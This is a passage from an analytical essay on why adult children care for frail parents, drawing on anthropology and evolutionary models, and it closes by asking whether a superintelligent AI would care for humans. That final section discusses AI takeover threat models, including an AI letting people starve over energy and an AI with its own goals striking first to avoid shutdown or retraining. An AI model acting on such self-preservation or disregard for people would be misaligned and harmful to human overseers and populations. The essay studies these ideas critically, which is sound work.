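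That fits altruism reasonably well, and the shift after 75 is harder to explain if care closely follows usefulness, because grandparents that old are usually less help with grandchildren. But a pension also gives old people more money to give, so the difference between countries is weak evidence of what their children feel.

A motive can be altruistic and still weaken when circumstances change. In *The Ways of Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz (2018) distinguish what a desire is about from the mechanism that produces it. A desire is altruistic in content if it aims at someone else's welfare, even if the mechanism behind it evolved because it increased the helper's own reproduction. On Chu and Lee's account, a daughter's wish to feed her mother is a desire of this kind. Evolved mechanisms also respond to particular cues, as when a baby's crying produces an urge to soothe it. Piccinini and Schulz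 point out that people feel more or less empathy depending on whether the other person belongs to their group and has behaved fairly. So a daughter's love for her mother might be sincere and still fade as her mother became a burden.

Garay and colleagues suggest that selection may have left people with an innate tendency to honour their parents, even where the conditions that favoured it no longer hold. They see a gap between morality and selection, because a commandment applies even under conditions where selection would not favour the behaviour.

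Their suggestion about a change in the conditions of life is easy to believe, because public pensions have existed for only a few generations, too short a time for selection to remove a motive that pensions made redundant. But some mothers grew frail in every generation, so selection had many chances to favour daughters whose devotion stopped when their mothers declined. If daughters remained devoted after that point, there must be a reason for it.

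### When selection would tie care to usefulness

Piccinini and Schulz describe a "helper's decision problem" that offers a general reason why care for parents may not depend on their help. Whether helping is evolutionarily advantageous depends on factors such as how closely related the other individual is, whether they will return the help, and whether others punish those who refuse. No animal can work all this out each time, so selection favors shortcuts that are good enough most of the time, such as "help offspring in need". "Help your mother when she is in need" could be another.

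A little algebra shows when such a rule would survive. Let p be the share of the time that an old parent is useful enough to be worth feeding. Let B be what her child gains by feeding her then, C what the child loses by feeding her when she is useless, and e the chance of misjudging which she is. A child who always gives gains pB − (1 − p)C on average. A child who checks first avoids most of the losses, but sometimes refuses a parent who would have repaid the food. Checking does better when

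(1 − p) × (1 − e) × C > p × e × B

Suppose that old parents are useful 90 percent of the time. If B and C are equal, checking is worthwhile only for a child who is wrong less than 10 percent of the time. If B is three times C, the limit is below 4 percent. But if C is three times B, as it might be when a family has to carry a bedridden woman from camp to camp, checking is worthwhile even for a child who is wrong almost a quarter of the time.

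Two animal studies fit this pattern, although both concern kinship instead of usefulness. Meerkats live in groups of mostly close relatives, so p is high. Duncan, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of indiscriminate altruism in a cooperatively breeding mammal*, found that meerkats don't adjust their help to how closely related they are to the pups or group mates they're helping. In the accompanying model, helping everyone can do better than favouring kin if most of the group are close relatives and the animals sometimes mistake who is related to whom. For long-tailed tits, small birds that help at one another's nests, p is lower because helpers are on average not very closely related to the broods they feed. But the help does a great deal of good and takes fairly little from the helper. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* concludes that this has selected for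 rules under which a substantial proportion of helpers care for unrelated birds and gain nothing by it.

For human parents, p was probably high, since few foragers lived long past the age at which they stopped producing a surplus. The argument is weaker on e, because a woman who has lived beside her mother for 40 years knows whether her mother can still dig, while a meerkat may not recognize its cousin. Mistakes are much more likely with illness, because a mother who is helpless with fever this week may mind the children for another ten years. We might therefore expect selection to preserve a general motive to help parents when they are sick and in small ways, but to make help depend more on their usefulness when incapacity is obvious, lasting and a heavy burden.

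People's choices seem to shift with the stakes. Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in imagined situations. In life-or-death situations, they tended to choose closer relatives, younger and healthier people, and premenopausal women. With everyday favours, kinship counted for less, and they preferred to help people who were sick, very young or very old. A simple general rule with an exception for emergencies would produce roughly this pattern. The choices were hypothetical, though, and someone who saves a child before a grandmother may only be thinking of how many years each has left. Choosing whom to save in an emergency is also quite unlike deciding whether to go on feeding one's mother from day to day.

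The persistence account is therefore plausible for moderate care but much less plausible for years of heavy nursing. It is compatible with the claim that care evolved because parents kept helping their children. The remaining accounts are alternatives to that claim.

### The bond formed in childhood

Small children who are frightened or hurt go to the person who looks after them. John Bowlby, the founder of attachment theory, thought that an evolved system produces this behaviour and stays active for life. Care for parents might then be a by-product of a bond that selection favoured because it kept infants safe.

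Karantzas and Simpson (2015), in *Attachment and Aged Care*, describe an explanation from the gerontologist Victor Cicirelli. A parent's illness threatens to take away someone who still makes the grown child feel secure, so the child tries to protect the parent and delay the loss. On this account, care should increase as the parent's health declines, the reverse of what we'd expect if care depended on the parent's usefulness. It should also go to whoever raised the child, whether or not they are biologically related.

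Several studies have found that daughters with a stronger attachment to their mothers give them more care, and that insecurely attached adults give less. But a mother who has always been helpful is probably easier to be attached to, so these correlations don't show whether the care comes from love or repayment. Karantzas and Simpson report that nobody had yet tested Cicirelli's mechanism. They also note that the same behaviour could come from a separate caregiving system, which responds to anyone's distress and shuts off when the distress ends. Adults can also often get their sense of security from a phone call, or just from thinking about their parents. If that is enough, the bond alone doesn't explain why anyone would spend years nursing a parent.

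Long-running surveys better show whether children are repaying something. Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues (2002), in *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course*, followed 501 Americans who had answered a survey in 1971, as adolescents or young adults, and measured the support they gave their parents between 1985 and 1997. Those who had spent more time doing things with their parents in 1971 gave more support. Early affection led to greater support when the mother was in poor health. Even children who had received no time, affection or money gave some support, and gave more as the years passed. The models of care as a return do not directly explain any of these findings, because they give no weight to what a parent did decades ago.

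Other results also count against the idea that adult children closely match their help to what their parents do for them. *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal?* (Hämäläinen and Arpino, 2020) examines whether Germans aged 25 to 45 did more for a parent after that parent had started doing more for them. Of 64 statistical models, three showed this and seven showed the opposite, and all the effects were very small. The parents were only about 60 on average, so most presumably needed little care yet. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* (2025) examines American parents at the point when their health began to limit them. Children were more likely to help if the parent had given them money or shared a home with them, though not in more recent cohorts. Whether the parent had looked after the grandchildren made no difference, even though childcare is the most important service in Chu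 and Lee's theory.

### Norms, reputation and property

Neighbours, priests and courts can make neglecting a parent more painful than caring for one. People may also internalise the norm that children should care for their parents. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that where a community rewards certain behaviour, people who have internalised the rule make fewer mistakes and don't have to work out each time whether to follow it. Care that follows a norm needn't fall when the parent stops being useful, unless the norm exempts children whose parents are helpless. It should fall when nobody would find out, but even that is uncertain. *Why humans might help strangers* argues that if being seen to be unhelpful does more damage than helping unobserved, selection might favour people who usually behave as if someone were watching.

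A reputation for helping without calculating could also be valuable. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) models why people trust those who cooperate without first checking how much they would give up. Such people show that a large temptation won't sway them, which makes them more attractive partners. If this carries over to families, a man who abandons his mother once she stops being useful saves some food but gives his wife and friends reason to expect the same treatment. Caring for her would then benefit him through other people's trust, even if she could give nothing back. The idea is attractive because it explains why care would continue when it looks most wasteful, but the model isn't about parents and nobody seems to have tested it on them.

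An old man who can't lift a hoe can still decide who gets the field, so he has something to offer until he signs it over. If children care for parents to gain property, care should depend on what a parent owns and can still withhold, and it should drop after the handover. The American evidence gives this little support. In *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, being in a parent's will did not predict help. *Social Exchange in Intergenerational Relationships over the Family Life Course* (Silverstein, Lakomý and colleagues, 2024) followed 470 baby-boom children and also found little sign that they were caring for their mothers in the hope of an inheritance. Land mattered far more to an eighteenth-century Finnish son than a will does to most Americans, so property could still explain a good deal of care among farmers, but it can hardly explain care among foragers, who own almost nothing they could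 leave.

### Caring in front of the children

In 1996 Cox and another economist, Oded Stark, proposed that people look after their parents partly to teach their own children to do the same. They called this the demonstration effect. For example, a woman nurses her mother while her children are at home to see it, and 30 years later they nurse her. The grandmother doesn't have to be useful, and if anything the lesson is clearer when she is helpless. If the proposal is right, people without children should do less for their parents, because they have no one to teach.

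The theory assumes that children copy what they see, which is a large part of what it needs to explain. A perceptive child might instead learn to be kind to their mother only when their own children are watching. The theory also works much better as economics than as biology. A woman of 40 may sensibly want to be comfortable at 75, but natural selection favors her comfort at that age only if her survival adds to the number of her descendants. An evolutionary version of the demonstration effect therefore depends on how useful old people are.

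*A causal test of the demonstration effect theory* uses the fact that parents don't normally choose whether they have a son or a daughter. In Romanian data, having a young daughter affected parents' contact with the grandparents differently from having a young son. This suggests that children influence how their parents treat the older generation. But people can have contact with their parents without caring for them, and grandparents may simply behave differently around girls and boys. In a 2024 study, Silverstein and colleagues found that mothers who had helped their own parents later received more emotional support from their children. Cox and Stark would predict this, but we would also see it if some families were just warmer than others.

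### What each account predicts

Care for a helpless parent would be evidence against only one of these accounts, the one in which the motive to care closely tracks the parent's usefulness. The best cases for distinguishing the other accounts are parents with no property, carers with no children, and parents who did not raise the child now caring for them.

| Account | When the parent can no longer help | What else should change the amount of care |
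|---|---|---|
| Return on help, with a motive that follows usefulness | Falls sharply | How many young grandchildren the parent could look after |
| Return on help, with a general motive | Continues, unless it becomes very demanding | How much the parent needs, and whether others provide it |
| Childhood bond | Rises as the parent fails | Who raised the child, and how close they were |
| Norms and reputation | Continues, unless the norm exempts the helpless | Whether other people would find out |
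| Control of property | Continues until the parent hands it over | What the parent owns and can still withhold |
| Demonstration | Continues while there are children to teach | Whether the carer has children at home |

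## How people treat parents who can no longer help

If people look after their parents for the sake of the parents' help, they should stop when that help ends. Frail parents are therefore the best test of this explanation, and the most revealing cases come from societies without pensions, hospitals or nursing homes. Some of these societies abandoned or killed old people. Others expected adults to chew food for parents who had lost their teeth, according to the BBC's *What happens when we're too old to be 'useful'?*

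### Counting the societies that abandoned or killed

Leo Simmons, an American sociologist, published the first large comparison in 1945. He read accounts of 71 peoples, from the Polar Eskimo to the Aztecs, and scored each on 56 topics related to old age, separately for men and women. A practice scored 0 if a source clearly stated that it was absent, and 3 if it was dominant or very important. Simmons later wrote in *Aging in Primitive Societies* that accounts of nearly a third of the 71 peoples described a custom of killing old people violently. He called neglect and abandonment "fairly frequent".

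Later surveys found somewhat less killing. Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* reports that the anthropologist Anthony Glascock found killing in about a fifth of a worldwide sample and some kind of unsupportive treatment in 84 percent. UIA's *Gerontocide*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, cites a comparison of about 95 societies, of which 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them or left them exposed to the weather.

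All these figures count societies rather than people, so a group that killed one helpless woman in a generation counts for as much as a group that killed most of its helpless women. The 84 percent includes treatment much milder than killing or abandonment, and it doesn't mean most families in those societies treated their parents badly.

The information behind the figures is also incomplete. Rudmin (2006), in *Cross-Cultural Correlates of the Ownership of Private Property*, reanalysed Simmons's scores. Even for the best-documented people, the Iban of Borneo, 40 of the 112 scores were missing, and for two peoples 100 were missing. Only 36 of the 63 peoples Rudmin could use had any score for killing the old. If sources discuss the subject for only about 40 of Simmons's 71 peoples, roughly half of those with any information had the custom. But travellers had little reason to record that a people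 did not kill their old, so the true share is probably lower. Simmons also counted separately three Arctic peoples whom Rudmin treats as a single case because their customs had a common origin or had spread between them.

Maxwell and Silverman, anthropologists who made their own comparison in 1970, observed that ethnographies mostly mention the aged only in passing. There are also few frail people to observe. According to Sokolovsky, only about 3 percent of the people in a tribal village are over 65, so an anthropologist who lives among 200 people might meet six of them, of whom perhaps one or two are helpless. Much of what we know about the treatment of the frail must come from stories about earlier cases. People remember a killing for decades but seldom tell stories about everyday care, such as a daughter bringing her mother soup, so a few deaths could easily enter the literature as a custom.

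### The able old and the helpless old

Glascock found that the same society often supports some old people and hastens the deaths of others, depending mainly on whether they can still look after themselves. People in tribal societies usually start calling someone old in their forties or fifties, when their work or social role changes. They put the few who can barely manage basic tasks in a separate category, and most of those neglected or killed are in this group.

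Simmons found the same distinction. Different peoples spoke of the "overaged", the "useless stage" or the "sleeping period". He thought every society recognised such a stage, but that societies disagreed about when it began. Few people reached it, and almost none lived long afterwards.

In many places, old people could put off the useless stage for years by taking on lighter work. In wandering bands they kept the fire going, repaired tools, looked after small children and stayed awake at night to guard the camp. Old Polar Eskimo women who were too feeble to travel still tanned leather and shredded dried sinew with their worn teeth. Inca law required old people who were unfit for other work to serve as scarecrows in the fields. Simmons thought the old had the most opportunities among settled farmers, because a farmer could move gradually to easier tasks without having to keep up with anyone.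 These examples support Chu and Lee's theory, in which a mother who is too weak to forage looks after her grandchildren, although the Agta grandmothers over 60 did very little childcare.

Simmons concluded that old people were safest where they and the young needed each other. A young person in such a society could truthfully say, "Grandfather, this helps me more than it does you." His conclusion is close to the idea that children care for parents in return for their help. It counts against a simple version of the childhood bond account, which predicts that care increases as a parent declines.

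However, a parent who becomes helpless gives less and at the same time needs much more. A daughter whose care depends on her mother's usefulness would leave her behind, but so would a daughter who loves her mother and can't carry her. The surveys rarely separate these two cases. In 1981, the anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed that the position of old people depends on what they contribute, what they take and what valuable resources they control. Sokolovsky reports that researchers have studied control of resources extensively but have not tested the whole proposal on a large sample.

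Beliefs about death may also matter. *The Perception and Experience of Aging*, a textbook chapter, cites Judith Barker's research for the claim that people respect healthy elders but treat frail ones as a burden. Barker studied Niue, a Polynesian island, and called her account of its decrepit elderly *Between Humans and Ghosts*. If people avoid a dying woman because they fear her ghost, her usefulness has little effect on how they treat her. Simmons found that people often kept abandoning the elderly after the hardship that had caused the practice ended, especially when they feared the dead.

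### The Ache

The Ache of Paraguay are the best-known case of people killing the old because they were no longer useful. A man told Hill and Hurtado, "I customarily killed old women," and said that the women were afraid of him. According to the BBC, he explained that grandmothers helped with chores and babysitting, but that people could not be sentimental once the women were too old to be useful. The BBC reports that the usual method was an axe to the head, while TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* describes men breaking women's necks. Both say that old men went away to die, and TED specifies that they did so on the "white man's road".

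This fits the theory of care as a return on help almost too well. When the babysitting ended, so did the care.

But the killer may not have been the son of any of his victims. *An anthropological view of care of elderly people* (Martell, 2013) quotes him as saying that he killed his old aunts, and he doesn't mention his mother in the quotation. Only about a tenth of Ache women in their thirties lived with their mothers, so many old women probably had no daughter in the camp. His victims may have been mainly women with nobody to care for them. In that case, the killings would be better evidence of what happened to old people without children nearby than of how children treated their parents. Whether this was so makes a large difference to the argument, but the published quotations aren't enough to settle it.

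The death records also suggest that killing was less universal than the quotation implies. In Gurven and Kaplan's compilation, 9 of the 27 recorded deaths among forest-living Ache aged 60 or over were violent. Even if relatives committed all nine killings, the other two thirds of these deaths had other causes. Violence caused a larger share of deaths at ages 15 to 59, about 46 percent. The records don't show who killed the old people, and the Ache also suffered from skirmishes with rural Paraguayans. But another seven of the 27 deaths were accidents, which might include an old man who went off alone and drowned or got lost.

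Keeping a helpless person alive was very difficult in practice. Hurtado, Hawkes and colleagues found that Ache bands in the forest usually moved camp every day. Women carried the household's belongings in baskets that weighed 15 kilograms on average, along with one or two children who together weighed between 5 and 24 kilograms. Carrying a grandmother would have added to a typical load of 20 to 39 kilograms.

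The geographer Jared Diamond, who has compared the treatment of old people in many traditional societies, gives the same explanation for nomads in general. In UCLA's *Scholar Intrigued by How Societies Treat Their Elderly*, he says nomads must either leave the infirm behind or carry them through dangerous country along with children, weapons and other necessities. The BBC says frequent food shortages also made old people a heavier burden on the Ache than on many other peoples.

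Violent deaths fell from about 56 percent of all recorded Ache deaths in the forest to 4 percent of the 104 recorded after the Ache settled. We'd expect a fall if old people had been killed because they were hard to carry between camps, but most of the change was among children and younger adults. Gurven and Kaplan also attribute the fall in homicide to missionaries and the state, who arrived at about the same time. Missionaries could have reduced the killing of old women by preaching against it, even if the women were still just as hard to carry.

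### Feeding an old parent and carrying one

Having to feed a parent seems, alone, a weaker reason to abandon them. Old Tsimane mothers received 474 kilocalories a day. If four children shared the work, each would need about ten minutes a day to provide their part at the average rate at which hunter-gatherers get food.

A mother who can't produce any food needs much more from her children. To provide her with 2,000 kilocalories a day, four children would each have to forage for about 41 extra minutes, and an only child for almost three extra hours. That is a lot of work in a bad season, particularly for a family with small children. But children can quite easily support a weak mother who can walk and find some of her own food. Once she can't walk, extra food won't enable her to keep up with a group that moves every day.

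Even so, supporting the frail was probably not a major burden for most ancient families. In the forager data that Lee took from a 1994 study by Kaplan, the net amount of food that people have yet to give over the rest of their lives falls throughout adulthood until death. This makes it unlikely that the average person spent a long final period mainly receiving food, but a few people may still have needed a great deal.

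Private support for the old is more visible in modern populations because so many people live past 75, when families increasingly give them more than they receive from them. Chu and Lee think that public pensions arguably express the wish to support one's parents. But self-interest could explain much of why taxpayers fund pensions, since they expect to grow old and pensions relieve them of supporting their own parents. That possibility weakens the evidence pensions offer for a motive that doesn't depend on usefulness, even though taxpayers are supporting old people who have never helped them.

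The evidence that providing childcare leads to support later is also weak. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* found no such link. This is a problem for the idea that children consciously repay childcare, but less so for Chu and Lee's theory, in which nobody tracks who owes what.

### What old people own

Rudmin's reanalysis gives some idea of which conditions protected old people. He compared Simmons's scores with three measures of private property: how far a society recognised ownership of land and objects, how much its old people owned, and whether people could inherit land and goods. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means the practice was more common where private property was stronger.

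| Treatment of the old | Ownership of land and objects | Property owned by old people | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family support for men | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Family support for women | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Abandonment of men | −0.42 | −0.60 | −0.38 |
| Abandonment of women | −0.36 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Killing of men | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Killing of women | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

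Peoples with more private property abandoned their old people less, and the link was statistically significant on every measure. It was strongest when the old people themselves owned the property, as we'd expect if children care for parents partly to get their land or cattle. Simmons observed that property rights protect even a feeble owner, because society enforces them. But he scored old people's property and their treatment from the same accounts. If he thought a people honoured its elders, he may have given it high marks for both, so the numbers in the middle column are probably too large.

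Property ownership was also correlated with permanent settlement and farming. A parent in a farming village might be safer because she owned the field, because nobody had to carry her, or because there was always some easy work she could do. Only about 30 societies have usable scores for abandonment, which is too few to separate these explanations.

Killing was not significantly linked to any of the property measures, possibly because there were so few societies, or because killing depends more on belief and custom, whereas abandonment depends mainly on whether a group has to move. Among the Kaulong of New Britain, for example, the killing of widows had nothing to do with frailty. Until the 1950s, a widow's brothers or son routinely strangled her immediately after her husband died, according to Diamond as quoted by Martell. A strong widow of 45 could have gathered food and minded grandchildren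 for another 20 years. A theory based on a mother's usefulness can't explain why her son would kill her, so not every killing of an older person is a judgement about what she could still contribute.

### The !Kung and the value of memory

Garay and colleagues quote Biesele and Howell, who wrote that the !Kung, one of the San peoples of southern Africa, value and respect their old people highly. Another textbook chapter, *Aging and the Elderly*, attributes the San's respect for old people to the elders' knowledge of their people's history, its members' characters, and where to find food in any weather.

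Diamond, however, lists the San among the peoples who left old or sick members behind when the camp moved. Both reports can be true. A band might respect a man of 65 and feed him for years, then leave him when he could no longer walk to water. Customs may also have differed among San peoples.

Gurven and Kaplan's records contain 52 deaths of !Kung aged 60 or over. Illness and degenerative disease caused 48, and violence or accidents caused four, or 8 percent, compared with 59 percent among the forest Ache. The old !Kung were much safer from violence. The records are less helpful about abandonment, because if an old woman became ill and died after the others had left, her death would probably be recorded as a death from illness.

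Knowledge could make an old person useful long after her body had failed. Scientific American's *Why I Want My Students to Read Jared Diamond's Latest Blockbuster* mentions Diamond's example of a southwest Pacific island where cyclones occasionally destroyed the crops and old people were a source of information about such rare events. Because this knowledge was rarely needed, a woman who remembered the last famine would look like a burden in ordinary years.

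An invented example shows how much this might be worth. Suppose a disaster comes once in 40 years and a woman is helpless for the last four years of her life. The chance of a disaster in those years is about one in ten. If her advice would save five children, keeping her alive saves half a child on average. That is a large benefit for four years of food. But the five children would probably belong to several families, so the daughter who fed her would receive only part of the benefit. The benefit would be smaller still if another old person in the group remembered the same things.

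Maxwell and Silverman studied the link between information and esteem. Sokolovsky reports that later worldwide studies by Silverman and others largely confirmed it, but that only some kinds of control over information went with good treatment, particularly administration and giving advice. A reputation for supernatural power could be dangerous. In Europe between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, most of the people burned for witchcraft were middle-aged and older women.

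Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for why people respect useful elders than it first appears, because an elder who gives advice also has influence over how others treat her. It is unclear whether people respect the old because they give good advice or ask for their advice because they already respect them. Respect does not guarantee care either, since a society can honour its elders at ceremonies and still leave the helpless ones to die.

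### Killing as a duty to parents

Some people who killed or abandoned their parents described it as an act of devotion rather than as getting rid of a burden. According to a 1916 account quoted by Simmons, the Labrador Eskimo treated their old people with great respect but killed them when the old people found life a burden, usually at their own wish. They considered this a proof of devotion and believed that those who died violently and by choice went to a higher heaven, near the northern lights. Among the Chukchi of Siberia, according to TED, an old person in failing health could ask to die at the hands of a close relative.

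In many of the reports Simmons collected, old people urged their relatives to leave them behind, explaining that they had done the same to their own parents. In some cases the younger generation wanted to end the custom and the old insisted on it as a right. This is hard to explain if children were simply discarding parents who could no longer help.

Consent of this kind deserves some suspicion. The survivors usually told the story, and a woman who knows that her family is hungry and that everyone expects her to die has little freedom to refuse. Simmons found that being killed brought old people special honour in only about half the societies that practised it. He thought that for most people in most cultures, dying in old age was degrading, especially when it was slow.

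What families left with the old people they abandoned is better evidence of their feelings than what they said. It was a widespread custom to leave water, food, fuel and a lighted fire. A family so short of food that it abandoned a grandmother still gave her some, though she would never help the family again. If their care had depended only on her usefulness, they would have kept the food. The gift may have eased their guilt, satisfied a custom or appeased a ghost they feared, but it fits best with a general wish to help one's parents that gives way when the burden becomes too great.

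Simmons himself, however, saw "no evidence at all" that biology makes people look after their old parents, and thought that they do so only because cultures teach it. A culture can also enforce the duty through punishment. Maxwell describes a Chinese law under which a person who killed a parent was put to a slow death, and the schoolmaster who had taught the killer was beheaded. Such a law suggests that love for parents was not always enough to restrain people.

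The surveys rule out an instinct strong enough to protect parents everywhere, but not a weaker tendency that responds to circumstances, because that would also lead to care in some societies and abandonment in others. Mothers in many societies have killed newborns they could not raise, and few people conclude that maternal love is purely cultural. Simmons was writing before Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964, so nobody had yet worked out when selection might favour help for relatives.

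The surveys score whole societies, and most of them put all frail people into a single category, so evidence about individuals is missing. A good test would follow frail people in one society and record what they had done for their children, what they could still do and how much care they needed. If usefulness matters most, a bedridden woman who gives good advice should get more care than an equally bedridden woman with dementia. If children repay the past, a devoted mother should get more care than a neglectful one when neither can help any longer.

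### Toothless and disabled fossils

Fossils of people who survived serious disabilities are sometimes offered as proof that care for the old is ancient. The oldest famous case is a skull from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old. Its owner had lost all but one tooth, and bone had filled the empty sockets, so he or she must have lived for a considerable time without being able to chew properly. Much later, a Neanderthal man at Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived for years after injuries that probably blinded him in one eye and left him without the use of his right arm.

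Companions may well have helped them both, but the case for help is stronger at Shanidar, because a man with one good arm and one good eye would have had trouble hunting and defending himself. The toothless person could have pounded meat with a stone or eaten marrow and other soft food, and apes and monkeys sometimes survive severe tooth loss without help.

Neither skeleton shows who the helper was, who could have been a mate, a brother or a friend. The Shanidar man was probably in his forties, so his own children are unlikely to have been his only support. The fossils are also a biased sample, because someone whose relatives left him beside a trail would have died soon afterwards. His bones would show no sign of long survival, and scavengers would probably have destroyed them.

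Bones reveal little about what a disabled person could do for others. A toothless woman might have been able to watch a child, keep a fire going or remember where to find water in a drought, but her skull would look the same if she could do none of these things and her family fed her anyway.

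## Whether an AI would have a reason to care for weaker humans

Some people hope that an AI far more capable than humans would look after them because they made it, much as grown children look after the parents who raised them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, describes readers who respond to an argument about something else by insisting that superintelligences will "love us like parents". (A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything.)

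Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but grown offspring care for their parents in only a few species, and not in all primates. Yudkowsky and Soares think several conditions had to combine in human ancestors for this to evolve. Large brains made childhood long and demanding for parents. People lived in groups for defence, hunting and learning. The young could help with childcare and simple work before they were fully grown, and the old could still mind children and pass on vital knowledge. People who cared for their parents therefore left more descendants, because the parents helped to raise the carers' siblings or children. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "None of these things is likely to be true of AI."

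*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that a superintelligence could find or build something better than a human for almost any task. If it wanted a variety of opinions, for example, it could design many different AI minds, which would vary more than people do and use less energy. So an AI would have neither a child's feelings for humans nor a practical reason to keep them.

### The argument in three premises

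The case against the hope comes down to three claims:

1. Grown children came to care for their parents because of particular conditions in human evolution, including old parents who could still help.
2. Those conditions will not hold between humans and a far more capable AI.
3. Nothing else will make such an AI care for humans.

The claim about human evolution is plausible but unproved, since nobody has properly tested the models behind it, and care may owe as much to childhood bonds or social norms. This uncertainty adds little support to the hope that an AI would care for weaker humans. If care grows out of the bond between a frightened infant and whoever comforts it, an AI has no such infancy either. Killer whales also meet several of the conditions, yet nobody has shown that they care for ageing parents. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that all their conditions together might not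 be enough.

The claim that none of the conditions will hold is too broad for the present, since developers invest heavily in each new system and AI still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But the hope is about a later time, when AI no longer needs this help, and the claim is much stronger then.

The weakest claim is that only evolution could produce care. Speech also has a long evolutionary history that no AI shares, yet AI systems use language fluently because developers trained them on human writing. Lacking that evolutionary history removes one reason to expect an AI to care, but it doesn't make care impossible.

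### The conditions for care, applied to AI

Chu and Lee, like Garay and colleagues, built their models for early human families, so applying them to AI is a loose inference. The table compares the two cases.

| Condition in the models | Grown children and old parents | A far more capable AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| The giver gets resources more easily than the receiver | Usually true | True |
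| The receiver's help is worth more to the giver than what the giver gives up | True until the parent is frail, at best | True only while AI lacks a better way to get the same help |
| The receiver spends the time or strength gained on the giver's behalf | Plausible after menopause | Doubtful, because people have children and plans of their own |
| The receiver would do much worse without support | Often true in old age | False if people keep their land and sunlight |
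| The giver's descendants inherit the habit of giving | Assumed | Depends on which systems developers or AIs choose to copy |

If humans are no use to AI at all, selection in both models doesn't favour AI supporting them, however badly they need it, just as it doesn't favour supporting an old mother who can't help.

Unlike a frail parent, however, humans can feed themselves, so they mainly need an AI to leave them enough to live on. That might take very little from a superintelligence that could collect most of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and compares sparing that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Yudkowsky is right that being able to afford it gives the man no reason to pay. But because the amount is so small, even a slight concern for people could be enough if it was the right kind of concern.

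The last row of the table is more favourable to humans. Developers currently decide which AI systems to keep and copy, and they can favour those that treat people well. Old mothers never had that much control over what their children inherited. This control lasts only as long as people make these decisions, and developers using it would favour systems that only seem caring as much as systems that do care.

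In people, a general habit of helping parents may also survive partly because it's hard to judge who will be useful again. A superintelligence could probably judge people's usefulness much better than a daughter can judge her mother's, so this reason for indiscriminate kindness would mostly disappear.

### Trade with a stronger partner

People who doubt that an AI would bargain with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, replies that we don't because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. An AI could tell us both. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects or inspecting the inside of a wall. Grace guesses that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day.

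Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything humans can do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. But being able to communicate isn't much protection by itself. Horses can follow instructions, and Yudkowsky points out that they were still sent to glue factories once there were cars.

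In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AIs with their own goals the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. Such an AI would therefore have reason to attack first, and humans would have reason to attack before it did. If it had these rights, both sides could gain more from years of ordinary trade than from a fight.

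An AI would have a reason to trade with humans only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might offer people something, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining its computers, so that it could save its processing power for mathematics.

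Whether people can live on working for an AI depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, hiring humans makes sense because people don't need chips to survive. If it is short of energy, people use up energy it wants, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to let people starve.

A rough calculation shows why humans might struggle to compete with machines on energy. Yudkowsky puts a human body's power use at 100 watts, or 2,400 watt-hours a day, so someone who works eight hours a day uses 300 watt-hours for each hour of work. If a machine can do the same work with less, an AI that is short of energy loses by supporting the person. Growing the person's food takes even more energy than the body uses, because crops turn only a small part of the sunlight they receive into food.

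A shortage of chips might not protect people for long either, because instead of doing a job itself or hiring a human, the AI could build a simple machine that does the job without using its best chips. The argument about better means is strongest here. Comparative advantage shows that two parties who both go on existing can gain from trade, but it doesn't show that a human's wage will cover the land and food that a human needs.

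### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages if AI can do every kind of useful work and computing power keeps growing. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Wages stay above zero, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before such AI existed. But they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

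Restrepo also explains why humans and AI wouldn't simply divide the work between them. The supply of human work is roughly fixed, so an essential task left entirely to people would eventually hold back everything else. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of every essential task. Only work the economy can grow without, which might include crafts and hospitality, could remain entirely human.

Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and human brains would then make up less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Replacing a worker may also take less computing capacity than a brain has. If software can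 do an accountant's job with a thousandth of a brain's capacity, the most the accountant can earn falls accordingly.

People could also live on what they own. Most income in Restrepo's economy goes to computing power, and humans might own much of that computing power, as an old farmer may still own the field his sons work. But property protects a weak owner only while society enforces property rights, and nobody could enforce them against an AI stronger than any government.

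### Bargaining with an AI that could win

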